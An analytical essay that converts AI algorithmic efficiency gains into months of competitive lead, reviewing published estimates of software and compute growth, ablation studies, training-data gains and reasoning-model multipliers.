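A rival can copy a method, but it has to buy or rent the chips. If R is the ratio of the leader's training compute to the follower's, and both grow at the same rate, the steady-state formula becomes

lead = (ln R + s · d) / g

If the leader has ten times the follower's compute, the lag is six months and all software progress is secret, the middle-case lead is 12.6 months. Instant copying would remove 2.4 of those months, and the other 10.2 would remain until the follower's compute grew faster than the leader's. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China steals American algorithmic secrets and even finished models, but never fully closes the gap because it has less compute. A scenario can't show that this would happen, but Mertens and colleagues also conclude from their data that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without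 better access to compute.

If the gain grows with scale, a rival with less compute also gets less from the copied method, as Epoch AI points out. Suppose a method gives the leader a 10× multiplier, and the multiplier is proportional to training compute to the power 0.2. A rival with a tenth of the compute gets only 6.3× from a perfect copy, which leaves the leader another 2.0 months ahead.

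## How fast effective compute grows: statistical estimates from released models

All the leads above depend on G, and the three reference cases assumed a value for it. The real value is uncertain, mostly because software progress is hard to measure. Researchers can work out a model's training compute from its size, its data or the hardware, but nobody can directly observe the quality of a developer's methods. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives the published range for software progress as 3× to 60× a year.

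The conversion is still useful despite this wide range, because the lead depends on G only through its logarithm. If training compute grows 5× a year, an insight that raises efficiency tenfold gives a lead of 10.2 months when software progress is 3× a year and 4.8 months when it is 60×. A twentyfold difference in the estimate of software progress therefore changes the lead by a factor of about two.

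### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the five largest language models at each date has grown 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Their training compute has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. If software progress adds a factor of 3× a year, an insight that raises algorithmic efficiency tenfold is worth 11.1 months of lead at 4× compute growth and 9.6 months at 6×, so errors in the estimated past trend make little difference.

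Whether the trend will continue matters more. Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has already fallen from roughly 6× in 2023 to 2.5×, the rate in the slow case. Training runs outgrew the chip supply partly because they became longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of scaling since 2018 to longer training, and without that third, growth of 5× a year would have been 2.9×. Runs can't lengthen indefinitely, so growth may slow after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips.

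Getting more chips also takes longer at larger scales. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent up to $30 million worth almost immediately, but needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips and one to two years to build a data center for hundreds of thousands. If it has to wait for a new cutting-edge chip factory, the delay is four to five years. Investors will probably also want to see the returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2× a year in 2025, a pace that leads to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expects one around 2035. (Lead times can shrink, though. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days.)

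Even the past trend was less smooth than a single growth rate suggests. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training (the training that follows the main run) with a smaller model.

### Two ways to infer software progress

The more intuitive method is to choose a capability level and track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. If the first model to reach that level took 10²⁵ FLOP and the minimum a year later was 10²⁴, software progress was 10× that year. In practice, researchers fit a line through several successive models that set a new low, then repeat this for other capability levels.

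Each line usually has only a handful of points, so a single outlier can ruin the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute, probably because Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its capability. Extrapolating from these two models alone would give a fivefold gain every month, or 5¹² (about 240 million) a year.

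The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems, with capability depending on training compute and release date. The estimate of software progress is the improvement left after accounting for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth as the part of economic growth that measured inputs don't explain. The method uses far more data, but any error in the estimated effect of compute also biases the estimate of software progress.

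### The estimates

The best-known estimate is historical. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted

L = E + A/(q_N · N)^α + B/(q_D · D)^β

where L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the error that remains however large the model gets. The factors q_N and q_D represent how well the methods use parameters and data, and both grow exponentially with the calendar year. On this fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which is 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. The original 95% interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to between 1.8× and 6.3× a year. A later calculation with updated data, which Epoch AI reports, widened it to between 1.5× and 64×. The estimate covers only the main training run and stops before reasoning models existed.

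The paper behind the ECI is more recent. Ho and colleagues fitted their capability scale to 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models. Using the average LLaMA slope of 0.168 for the effect of compute, they measured how fast frontier models improved beyond what their compute explained. The answer was 0.297 units a year, so the yearly efficiency gain is

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6×

This estimate is very sensitive to the LLaMA slope because it involves dividing by that slope. The LLaMA 2 models alone give 4× a year and the LLaMA 3.1 models alone give 20×. The intervals for the three families together span 1× to 50×.

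Other methods gave different estimates from much the same data. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20× a year (95% interval 7× to 40×). Tracking the model that needed the least compute to reach each of ten capability levels gave a median of about 10×, with results from 2× to 400×. When Ho and colleagues estimated the slope from all models instead of three families, they got only 2.7× for models at the capability frontier and 3.5× for those with the most efficient methods. They expect these estimates to be too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the slope for compute then includes some of the effect of better methods.

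Whitfill and colleagues used a different measure of capability, the time horizon from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The calculation is

software progress = (growth of time horizon) / (effect of compute on time horizon) − (growth of training compute)

with every growth rate in logarithms. It gives 1.265 a year, or about 3.5×, with a 95% interval from 2× to 37×. Epoch AI's overview lists this as 3×, which makes a tenfold insight look about half a month more valuable than 3.5× does. The estimate includes gains from post-training, but the effect of compute comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

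The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that used the least training compute to reach each of several levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The median rate across levels is 16× a year, and an average using weights Scher chose subjectively is about 60×. The median seems much safer than the average because one level alone gives 30,000× a year. Scher expects 20× overall, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

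Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and the 2025 papers, reviewed this evidence in February 2026 and settled on 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho describes the evidence as shoddy and says the estimate might change from day to day. One reason for doubt is that 10× a year would imply a millionfold efficiency gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are almost six years apart but have fairly similar designs. Ho suspects that better training data explains much of the gain, and that methods whose advantage grows with scale explain some of the rest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the same training compute, which implies a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year.

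The newest estimate, from October 2026, is lower still, at 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four earlier estimates to get this figure. Half the weight goes to Gundlach and colleagues, who studied the price of running open-weight models and found that efficiency on graduate-level science questions improved 3.2× a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other three estimates share the rest equally. They are the 2024 language-model estimate, a similar one for image recognition, and one that excludes all gains that depend on scale.

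Tadepalli wanted to know how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips could supply, which depends on the compute needed to run models, not to train them. The estimate that excludes scale-dependent gains is only 0.09 a year. Followers that train larger models get these gains too, so there is little reason to exclude those gains from background growth. Removing that estimate and keeping the other weights in the same proportions raises the average to 3.0×.

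*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats it as a good sign that the 2024 estimate, the study of prices and Amodei's figure of 4× a year nearly agree, all implying halving times between six and eight months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2024 estimate is about the main training run, the price study is about running costs, and Amodei's figure is an executive's guess.

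With training compute growing 5× a year, the rule converts the estimates into these leads for a tenfold insight:

| Estimate | Software progress per year | Interval | Lead in months | Lead across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× (95%) | 10.9 | 13.6 to 7.6 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) | 10.2 | 13.7 to 4.8 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) | 9.7 | 12.1 to 5.3 |
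| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) | 8.1 | 17.2 to 5.0 |
| Anson Ho's judgement (2026) | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 7.1 | 12.0 to 5.0 |
| MIRI, median across levels | 16× | | 6.3 | |
| MIRI, Scher's judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) | 6.0 | 12.0 to 4.0 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | | 4.8 | |

### What could bias them

The 2024 model treats all developers as equally good in any given year. The most serious statistical objection comes from *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) by Parker Whitfill, who also led the time-horizon paper. Whitfill points out that developers differ, and that they choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

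If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, a regression that doesn't include a measure of their methods will attribute the whole improvement to data and underestimate software progress. It will overestimate software progress if good methods let developers succeed with less data. Whitfill thinks either is possible. In a simulation with the real dataset sizes and a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and unmeasured quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

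Weak evidence suggests that the real bias is upwards. In the equation above, β measures how much extra data helps. Experiments that hold the methods fixed put it at around 0.37, but the 2024 regression gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in the denominator, so it could be nine times too high. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would reduce 3× a year to only 1.13×, and a tenfold insight would be worth about 19 years. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass, since the experiments and the regression could disagree for many other reasons.

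Progress that slow is hard to reconcile with the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. The two 2025 papers are also less exposed to the problem, because they estimate the effect of compute within families of models that share a training recipe, but they rely on very few models.

Post-training can bias the estimates in either direction. The 2024 study leaves out the benefits of post-training, so it probably understates current progress. Later studies include those benefits because they use the benchmark scores of finished models, but their compute figures mostly cover the main training run. Any post-training compute they miss gets counted as an efficiency gain, and developers publish too little about that compute for anyone to correct the error. Anthropic has given an informal estimate of 3× a year for post-training progress, without explaining the number.

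Distilled models look too efficient for a similar reason, so Ho and colleagues left them out of their main analysis. Including them changed the result only from 6× to 5×, which suggests that distillation doesn't bias the estimate much. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so the main analysis may include some distilled models anyway. Even a frontier model such as OpenAI's o3 may have been distilled partly from GPT-4.5.

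Developers may also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which major developers had published scores with ten on which they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to less than three months of frontier progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. Tuning probably exaggerates progress a little, but it can't explain a gap between 3× and 20× a year.

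### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The largest disagreement, between about 3× and Scher's 16× to 60×, is partly about what to measure. Scher estimates how quickly developers can reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, often by copying methods and using distillation. Developers who advance the frontier with better methods have no stronger model to learn from.

For the conversion, G should be the rate at which the follower would progress without help from the leader's insight. The copying lag already accounts for that help, which is diffusion, so setting G to the 60× catch-up rate and also letting the rival copy the method after six months would count some of it twice. A catch-up rate is still useful for estimating how soon a developer with far less compute could match today's best models.

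The two can be hard to separate in practice, because every developer learns from others. If better data is the main source of progress, as Ho suspects, part of that progress comes from outside suppliers that sell to several developers. That part belongs in G, since a follower can buy it without copying the leader.

### Estimating G without separating compute from software

The lead depends on how much capability a tenfold increase in compute provides and how long the frontier takes to advance by that amount, not on how progress divides between compute and software. In the 2025 ECI paper, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability and the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, so an insight equivalent to ten times the compute gives a lead of about 8.4 months. This corresponds to G = 26×. The lowest and highest slopes among the LLaMA families give 6.0 and 10.0 months.

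Time horizons give similar results. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, the time horizon grows with training compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute makes it 2.8 times as long, or about one and a half doublings. Tadepalli reports that METR's updated trend has a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. An insight that multiplies efficiency by ten is then worth 9.7 months at the long-run pace (G of 17×) and 6.5 months at the recent one (G of about 70×).

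The ECI paper also shows an acceleration, with the best-fitting break in April 2024, when frontier progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. At the later pace, an insight that multiplies algorithmic efficiency by ten gives a lead of 6.7 months, close to the 6.5 months estimated from recent time horizons. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because both use Llama 3.1 models for part of the slope and both capability measures draw on much the same frontier models.

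This approach also avoids an easy mistake in combining published figures. Whitfill and colleagues obtained software progress by subtracting compute growth from total growth. If they subtracted too little, their software figure is too high, but the total is still right. Multiplying their software figure by someone else's estimate of compute growth carries the error into the new total.

The value of extra compute is the weak point, because it is estimated from a few families of open-weight models. If today's frontier developers gain more from a tenfold increase in compute than Meta did, G is lower and the leads are longer. With the slope of 0.22 that Ho and colleagues estimated from all models, the lead would be 11.1 months instead of 8.4.

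### Why these three reference cases

The middle case, 15×, combines the measured growth of training compute with software progress of 3×, which is close to the estimates from the 2012 to 2023 language models, from time horizons and from the price of running models. The total is also close to the 17× that the long-run time-horizon trend implies. G would also be 15× in another plausible future, where compute growth fell to 2.5× a year and software progress was 6×.

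The fast case keeps compute at 5× and uses Ho's judgement of 10× for software, which is also the ECI paper's median from tracking the models that reach a given capability with the least compute. The total of 50× is between the 26× from the ECI trend and the 70× from time horizons since 2023. The fast case is probably more accurate than the middle case for the period since 2024, so a tenfold insight today is probably worth seven or eight months rather than ten.

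The slow case assumes that training compute grows only as fast as current chip sales and that software progress returns to its older pace. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses what it calls a conservative estimate of 10× a year for effective compute, which lies between the slow and middle cases. At that rate, an insight that makes algorithms ten times more efficient is worth one year of lead. For forecasts several years ahead, the slow and middle cases deserve more weight than the recent pace suggests, because compute growth may well slow.

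The three cases leave out two estimates of the lead from a tenfold insight, 16.0 months using Whitfill's ninefold correction and 4.8 months using Scher's weighted average. Neither is a good basis for a reference case, because the correction is a rough calculation about one older dataset and the average depends heavily on a few extreme capability levels.

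## How large single insights have been: experiments and before-and-after comparisons

The rule needs a value for k, the efficiency multiplier, as well as the background growth rate. The most direct statement from an insider about the size of k is still Amodei's. He describes frequent multipliers of 1.2×, occasional ones of 2× and rare ones of 10×, which convert to 0.8, 3.1 and 10.2 months in the middle case. Six gains of 1.2× multiply to about 3×, a whole year of middle-case software progress, so a company could in principle keep up with the field without finding anything large.

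Amodei doesn't explain how anybody measured these multipliers or at what scale, and he includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises the possibility of double counting. Suppose a company gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips. It buys more chips, problems with the connections cut this to 40%, and clever engineering brings it back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5× multiplier, but an outsider who already counts the extra chips as compute growth would be counting the same gain again. The post's guess is that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, come to less than 10× in total. (Its author admits to having no experience of training language models.)

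### Changing one component at a time

Public experiments can at least check the smaller classes. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an older or simpler alternative. They retuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

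| Newer choice | Compared with | k | Months, middle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87× | 2.8 |
| AdamW, a training procedure that adapts its steps to each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× | 2.3 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original Transformer's encoding | 1.44× | 1.6 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× | 0.7 |
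| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09× | 0.4 |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05× | 0.2 or less |

All of these belong in Amodei's small and medium classes. None would give anyone a lead today, because every developer can read about them.

The months in the table also can't be added up. Multiplying the single gains by each other and by the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer predicts a total gain of 21.7×, or 13.6 months. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM directly, the gain was 7.9×, or 9.2 months. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a complete Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts, and anyone who judged the new engine by this test would overrate it.

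How much the gains overlap is less certain. The 7.9× and the 1.33× for reversing four Transformer improvements together both come from lines fitted to results from models of many sizes. When the researchers use individual training runs instead, they get 5.9× and 2.7×, respectively. The four improvements could therefore be worth 4.4 months rather than 1.3, which is still less than the 5.6 months expected from multiplying their separate gains.

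An earlier experiment, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), worked in the opposite direction, adding improvements to a stripped-down GPT-2. In a model with about 50 million parameters, layer normalisation gave 1.84×, rotary encoding 1.87× and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention on a chip, 1.06×. Adding all three gave 3.48×, close to their product of 3.65×. In a model with about 110 million parameters the figures were 1.80× and 1.92×. The gains barely overlapped, which makes sense if most of the problem with ablations comes from putting an old part into a system designed around newer ones. But this is a weak test, because only two of the three components had much effect.

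When the model doubles in size, the multiplier falls from 3.48× to 1.80× and the gain from 5.5 months to 2.6, although the paper classifies these methods as "compute-independent". Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers stopped every run after 50,000 steps, whereas full training takes about 600,000. Still, applying the small model's result to the larger one would overstate the lead by almost three months.

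Josephson (2025) also gives the 3.5× figure in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI. Josephson co-wrote the paper, and the article describes the same experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Estimates for rotary encoding give some idea of how well these numbers replicate. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.44× and cite another group that found 1.1× to 1.3×. Sanderson and colleagues measured 1.87× and 1.35× in their two models and derived 1.7× from the method's original paper. These estimates convert to between 0.4 and 2.8 months of lead, a wide range for one simple, published technique. Part of the spread may be real, because the gain probably depends on the length of the training texts.

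A multiplier counted in FLOP misses gains in training speed such as FlashAttention's. In the larger model, FlashAttention's multiplier was 1.00×, since it performs much the same operations, but training time fell from 484 to 320 minutes. A developer with a fixed number of chips could use the time saved to train with 1.5 times as much compute, which is worth 1.8 months. That gain shows up as growth in training compute instead, though Amodei's definition would include it.

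### The Transformer's multiplier at different scales

The Transformer is the only architectural change large enough to belong in Amodei's top class or well above it. To see how its advantage changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove, which they put at 1.9, and fitted a power law to each design's best results.

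| Point of comparison | k | Months, middle case |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9× | 9.2 |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29× | 14.9 |
| Typical compute of notable models in 2017 | 77× | 19.2 |
| Typical compute of notable models in 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 352× | 26.0 |

The months are the time an LSTM developer would need, at middle-case growth, to reach the Transformer's level without switching to it. The lead from this one invention varies across the rows from nine months to more than two years, so its multiplier means little without a stated amount of compute. The 352× doesn't include the Chinchilla change, which was worth another 3.7×, or 5.8 months.

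The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the experiments. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the study, says the runs used up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP for Transformers and under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. The 2023 compute figure is more than four orders of magnitude above the largest Transformer run. An LSTM would need 352 times as much compute to match the Transformer at that scale, or about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over seven orders of magnitude above the study's largest LSTM run.

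The fits look excellent, explaining at least 98% of the variation, and the exponents have margins of error of 0.001 or less. But this precision applies only to small models and doesn't rule out one of the lines bending at larger scales. The results have also changed between versions. In the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, Gundlach and colleagues put the total efficiency gain from all innovations by 2023 at 6,930×, while the latest version puts it at 3,360×.

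This matters less for a lead in months than it seems to. The two totals convert to 39 and 36 months, and even the range of 485× to 35,860× from varying the exponents becomes 27 to 46 months. An extrapolation can therefore be too rough to give a usable multiplier and still give a usable lead, provided the direction is right.

A badly tuned LSTM would exaggerate the effect. To guard against this, the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design, tried a two-layer LSTM but found it did worse than a one-layer LSTM at every size, and dropped a standard LSTM training technique because it hurt the results. They also admit that the field spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

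The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer provides a partial check on the 77× figure, because it compared the Transformer with other designs at translation. From English to German, the strongest competitor, a combination of several models, used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the basic Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸. From English to French, a larger Transformer did about as well as a similar combination that used 50 times as much compute. From these results, Sanderson and colleagues estimate an advantage of 20× to 50×, or 13 to 17 months. That is lower than 77×, but the task was translation and these competitors weren't LSTMs. The results confirm that the advantage was already large at the compute scales researchers used at the time.

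Most other improvements don't seem to grow this way. The exponent for a Transformer without the later refinements was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and changing the training procedure made little difference to the slope.

Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception. They contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each piece of text, which saves compute. Gundlach and colleagues allow at most 2× for this, based on earlier studies. Sanderson and colleagues prefer 7×, the speedup that Google researchers reported for their Switch Transformer. Forethought cites two scaling studies, one with a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other with 20× at 10²⁰. In both, the gain grows with compute, yet the larger gain comes from the smaller scale, so the two results can't be points on the same curve. In the middle case, 2× converts to 3.1 months of lead and 20× to 13.3, so the public evidence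 still leaves the value of this design uncertain by about ten months after years of widespread use.

### Do large insights need large experiments?

If the biggest advances need large amounts of compute to develop and validate, the companies with the most compute would also find the most valuable methods, and their leads in compute and algorithms would reinforce each other. Josephson argues that the biggest advances did need this much compute, and that methods that pay off at scale can look useless or harmful in a small test. The experiments found two such cases. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, had a multiplier of 0.67× in the smaller model and 0.93× in the larger one. Sparse attention, which lets each word attend to only some of the earlier ones, went from 0.52× to 0.96×.

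A critic replying to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* on the forum LessWrong points out that researchers first demonstrated the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention in runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below today's frontier. Multi-query attention is also a poor test case because it is meant to make finished models run faster, which the training experiments didn't measure. In its original paper, it cut the time to generate a word fragment from 46 to 3.8 microseconds.

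The critic's argument is stronger. Neither method produced a training gain at either size, so the experiments show only that a disadvantage disappeared. And the Transformer, the clearest case of a gain that grows with scale, already beat the LSTM by 7.9× in tiny models, so a small developer could have noticed its advantage. Josephson's weaker point still holds, though. Large companies can run medium-sized experiments that almost nobody else can, and this must help them recognise which methods will keep improving.

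### Better training data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments on data, which Gundlach and colleagues had not done. They chose a published model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of recipe and collection with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Since loss on different texts isn't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

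At the largest scale, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12.0× efficiency gain, and the newer model recipe gave 3.7×. These gains are equivalent to 11.0 and 5.8 months of lead, but each covers six years of work by many groups. The average yearly gain was 1.51× for data and 1.24× for recipes, or 1.8 months and one month. The 3.7× recipe gain, which covers public refinements to the Transformer from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, is smaller at this scale than the gain from one insight in Amodei's top class.

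Patel and Han argue that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their efficiency figures don't quite support this. The separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× multiply to 44×, but the newest recipe and data together improved on the 2019 pair by 1.57× a year, which is only 15× over six years. That is 12.0 months instead of 16.8. Some overlap therefore remains even when one discovery concerns data and the other architecture.

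Both results could be very different at the frontier. The gain from filtering may shrink, because small models have little capacity and so benefit unusually from carefully chosen text. Larger models can absorb much more, and strict filtering may leave them too little to train on. Small experiments may also understate the value of the recipes, since many refinements exist to stop very large training runs from failing or running out of memory, and these appear to add nothing to a small run that would have worked without them.

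A single dataset can apparently reach the top class too. Gundlach and colleagues mention a claimed 10× gain for DCLM, a public text collection from 2024. In the same study, though, most older web collections were within 3× of one another. The gain over a rival with one of the better older collections would be considerably smaller.

### Reasoning models

The best candidate for a recent tenfold insight is reasoning training, the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated its multiplier by comparing finished models:

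1. Take the GPT models without reasoning training and fit an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark score.
2. Find the score of a reasoning model, such as o1.
3. Read off how much pre-training compute the curve requires for that score.
4. Divide by the compute of the model that o1 was probably built on, GPT-4o.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimated multiplier is about 9×, or a lead of 9.7 months in the middle case. Ho and Berg made the same estimate with two mathematics benchmarks and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1× to 100×, or from no lead to 20.4 months, with a central estimate around 10×.

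Some of the variation comes from differences between tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking time, the multiplier was four times higher on a mathematics competition test than on GPQA, a difference of 6.1 months. Reasoning models barely improved at creative writing or at guessing where somebody took a photograph. In Epoch AI's collection, about 10% of benchmarks showed essentially no gain, while scores on most of the rest rose by more than five percentage points. Ho and Berg suspect that training works best where a computer can check the answer. Benchmarks consist largely of such tasks, so they probably overstate the gain for work in general.

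The measured gain from reasoning training also includes the effect of longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text with its extended mode on as with it off. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the training and the rest to the extra thinking. If the total is 10×, each half is about 3.2×, or 5.1 months. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the original model's compute, but the developer has to supply compute for the extra thinking every time somebody uses the model.

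Other biases push the estimate down. Newer GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute and understates how much more of it would match o1's improvement. Nobody outside the companies knows for certain which models to compare, either. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may include improvements unrelated to reasoning.

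Ho and Berg think the gain from reasoning training was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. The comparison depends on scale, since 10× is more than the Transformer's 7.9× in tiny models but far less than the extrapolated 352×. They also warn that the training run needed to match a very large multiplier may be impossible, because there isn't enough text to pre-train a model with many times the compute of xAI's Grok 4. In that case, a rival without reasoning training couldn't catch up by scaling alone, and the rule would understate the lead.

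### A jump and then a faster trend

A one-time gain should raise the capability trend without changing its slope. The ECI trend also became steeper, going from 6 to 14 points a year, and Epoch AI's fitted lines make it possible to separate the one-time rise from the change in slope.

When o1-preview and o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. The line for other models rises by 6.4 points a year before rounding, so the 4.7-point gap equals 8.8 months of ordinary progress. If effective compute was then growing 15× a year, the gap implies a multiplier of about 7×. At the slow case's growth rate of 7.5× a year, the multiplier would be 4.4×. Both are somewhat below Ho and Berg's 10×, which is expected because the index includes tasks where reasoning helps little. But the agreement is loose, because Epoch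 AI's 90% bands around the two lines overlap at that date.

By the end of February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the lines were 8.3 points apart. A developer that had stayed on the older trend would have gone from 8.8 to 15.5 months behind in less than half a year. A single tenfold improvement would not widen the gap like this. Reasoning training seems to have led to a series of further improvements, and developers could expand it quickly because it initially used so little compute, so part of the faster growth may be temporary.

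The timing makes it hard to credit reasoning models with the whole acceleration. The ECI trend broke in April 2024, five months before o1, although Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures, the exception being an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind, which may explain the exception, but the index also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a break reliably. Epoch AI has classified every new model since GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so there is no longer a comparison group.

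In the conversion, the initial jump belongs in k while only one developer has it. Once all developers train reasoning models, the faster growth belongs in G and makes each later insight worth fewer months.

### What small experiments and finished models leave out

Ablations on small models would probably not have revealed the value of reasoning training. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that happen, and a model with a few million parameters almost never solves a hard problem. Forethought notes that small models also level off at much lower performance under this kind of training. Controlled experiments are the best evidence that a change caused a gain, but they can only measure changes that already work in models cheap enough to train many times.

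Comparing finished models avoids that limit but lacks the control of an experiment. Nanochat, a small open project that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses as a sanity check, is an extreme example. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of computing, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. The roughly 600-fold saving is fairly solid. The post attributes 6× to cheaper hardware, 5× to better learning algorithms, 2.5× to tuning the software to the hardware and 8× to better data, but this split is a guess, and quite different splits would fit equally well.

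Nearly all of this evidence also concerns published methods or ones that outsiders could recognise in a released product. A multiplier that a company kept secret would appear only as an unexplained part of its models' performance. The experiments make multipliers of 1.2× and 2× look ordinary, and the Transformer and reasoning training show that 10× or more is possible. We have only Amodei's word for how often a company finds a 10× multiplier that it keeps secret.

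## How large an insight would have to be to outrun several years of progress

The rule T = ln k / g also works in the other direction. For a lead of T years over a rival that never copies the insight, a developer needs an efficiency multiplier of

k = G^T

Each extra year of lead multiplies the required size of the insight by a year's background growth, so the requirement rises very fast. The bracketed numbers in the table show how many tenfold insights would have to arrive together.

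| Lead | Slow (G = 7.5×) | Middle (G = 15×) | Fast (G = 50×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5× (0.9) | 15× (1.2) | 50× (1.7) |
| 2 years | 56× (1.8) | 225× (2.4) | 2,500× (3.4) |
| 3 years | 420× (2.6) | 3,400× (3.5) | 125,000× (5.1) |
| 5 years | 24,000× (4.4) | 760,000× (5.9) | 310 million× (8.5) |

In the middle case, one tenfold insight, the kind that Amodei says companies find every once in a while, is almost enough to outrun a year of progress. Outrunning three years would take three and a half such insights at once, and outrunning five would take nearly six. In practice it would probably take more, because improvements to the same system tend to overlap.

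The last three landmark discoveries listed in Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) are the Transformer in 2017, reinforcement learning from human feedback (the training behind chatbots) in 2022, and extended reasoning in 2024. If each multiplied efficiency by ten, the combined gain would be 1,000×, less than a third of what a three-year lead requires in the middle case. They also came years apart, and none of them stayed with one company.

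The Transformer may have been worth much more than 10×. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain of 352× for 2023, which converts to a lead of 35 months in the slow case, 26 in the middle case and 18 in the fast case. Their total for all innovations from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360×, almost exactly what a three-year lead requires in the middle case. To provide that lead, a single insight would have to give one developer about as much efficiency as the whole field gained in those eleven years.

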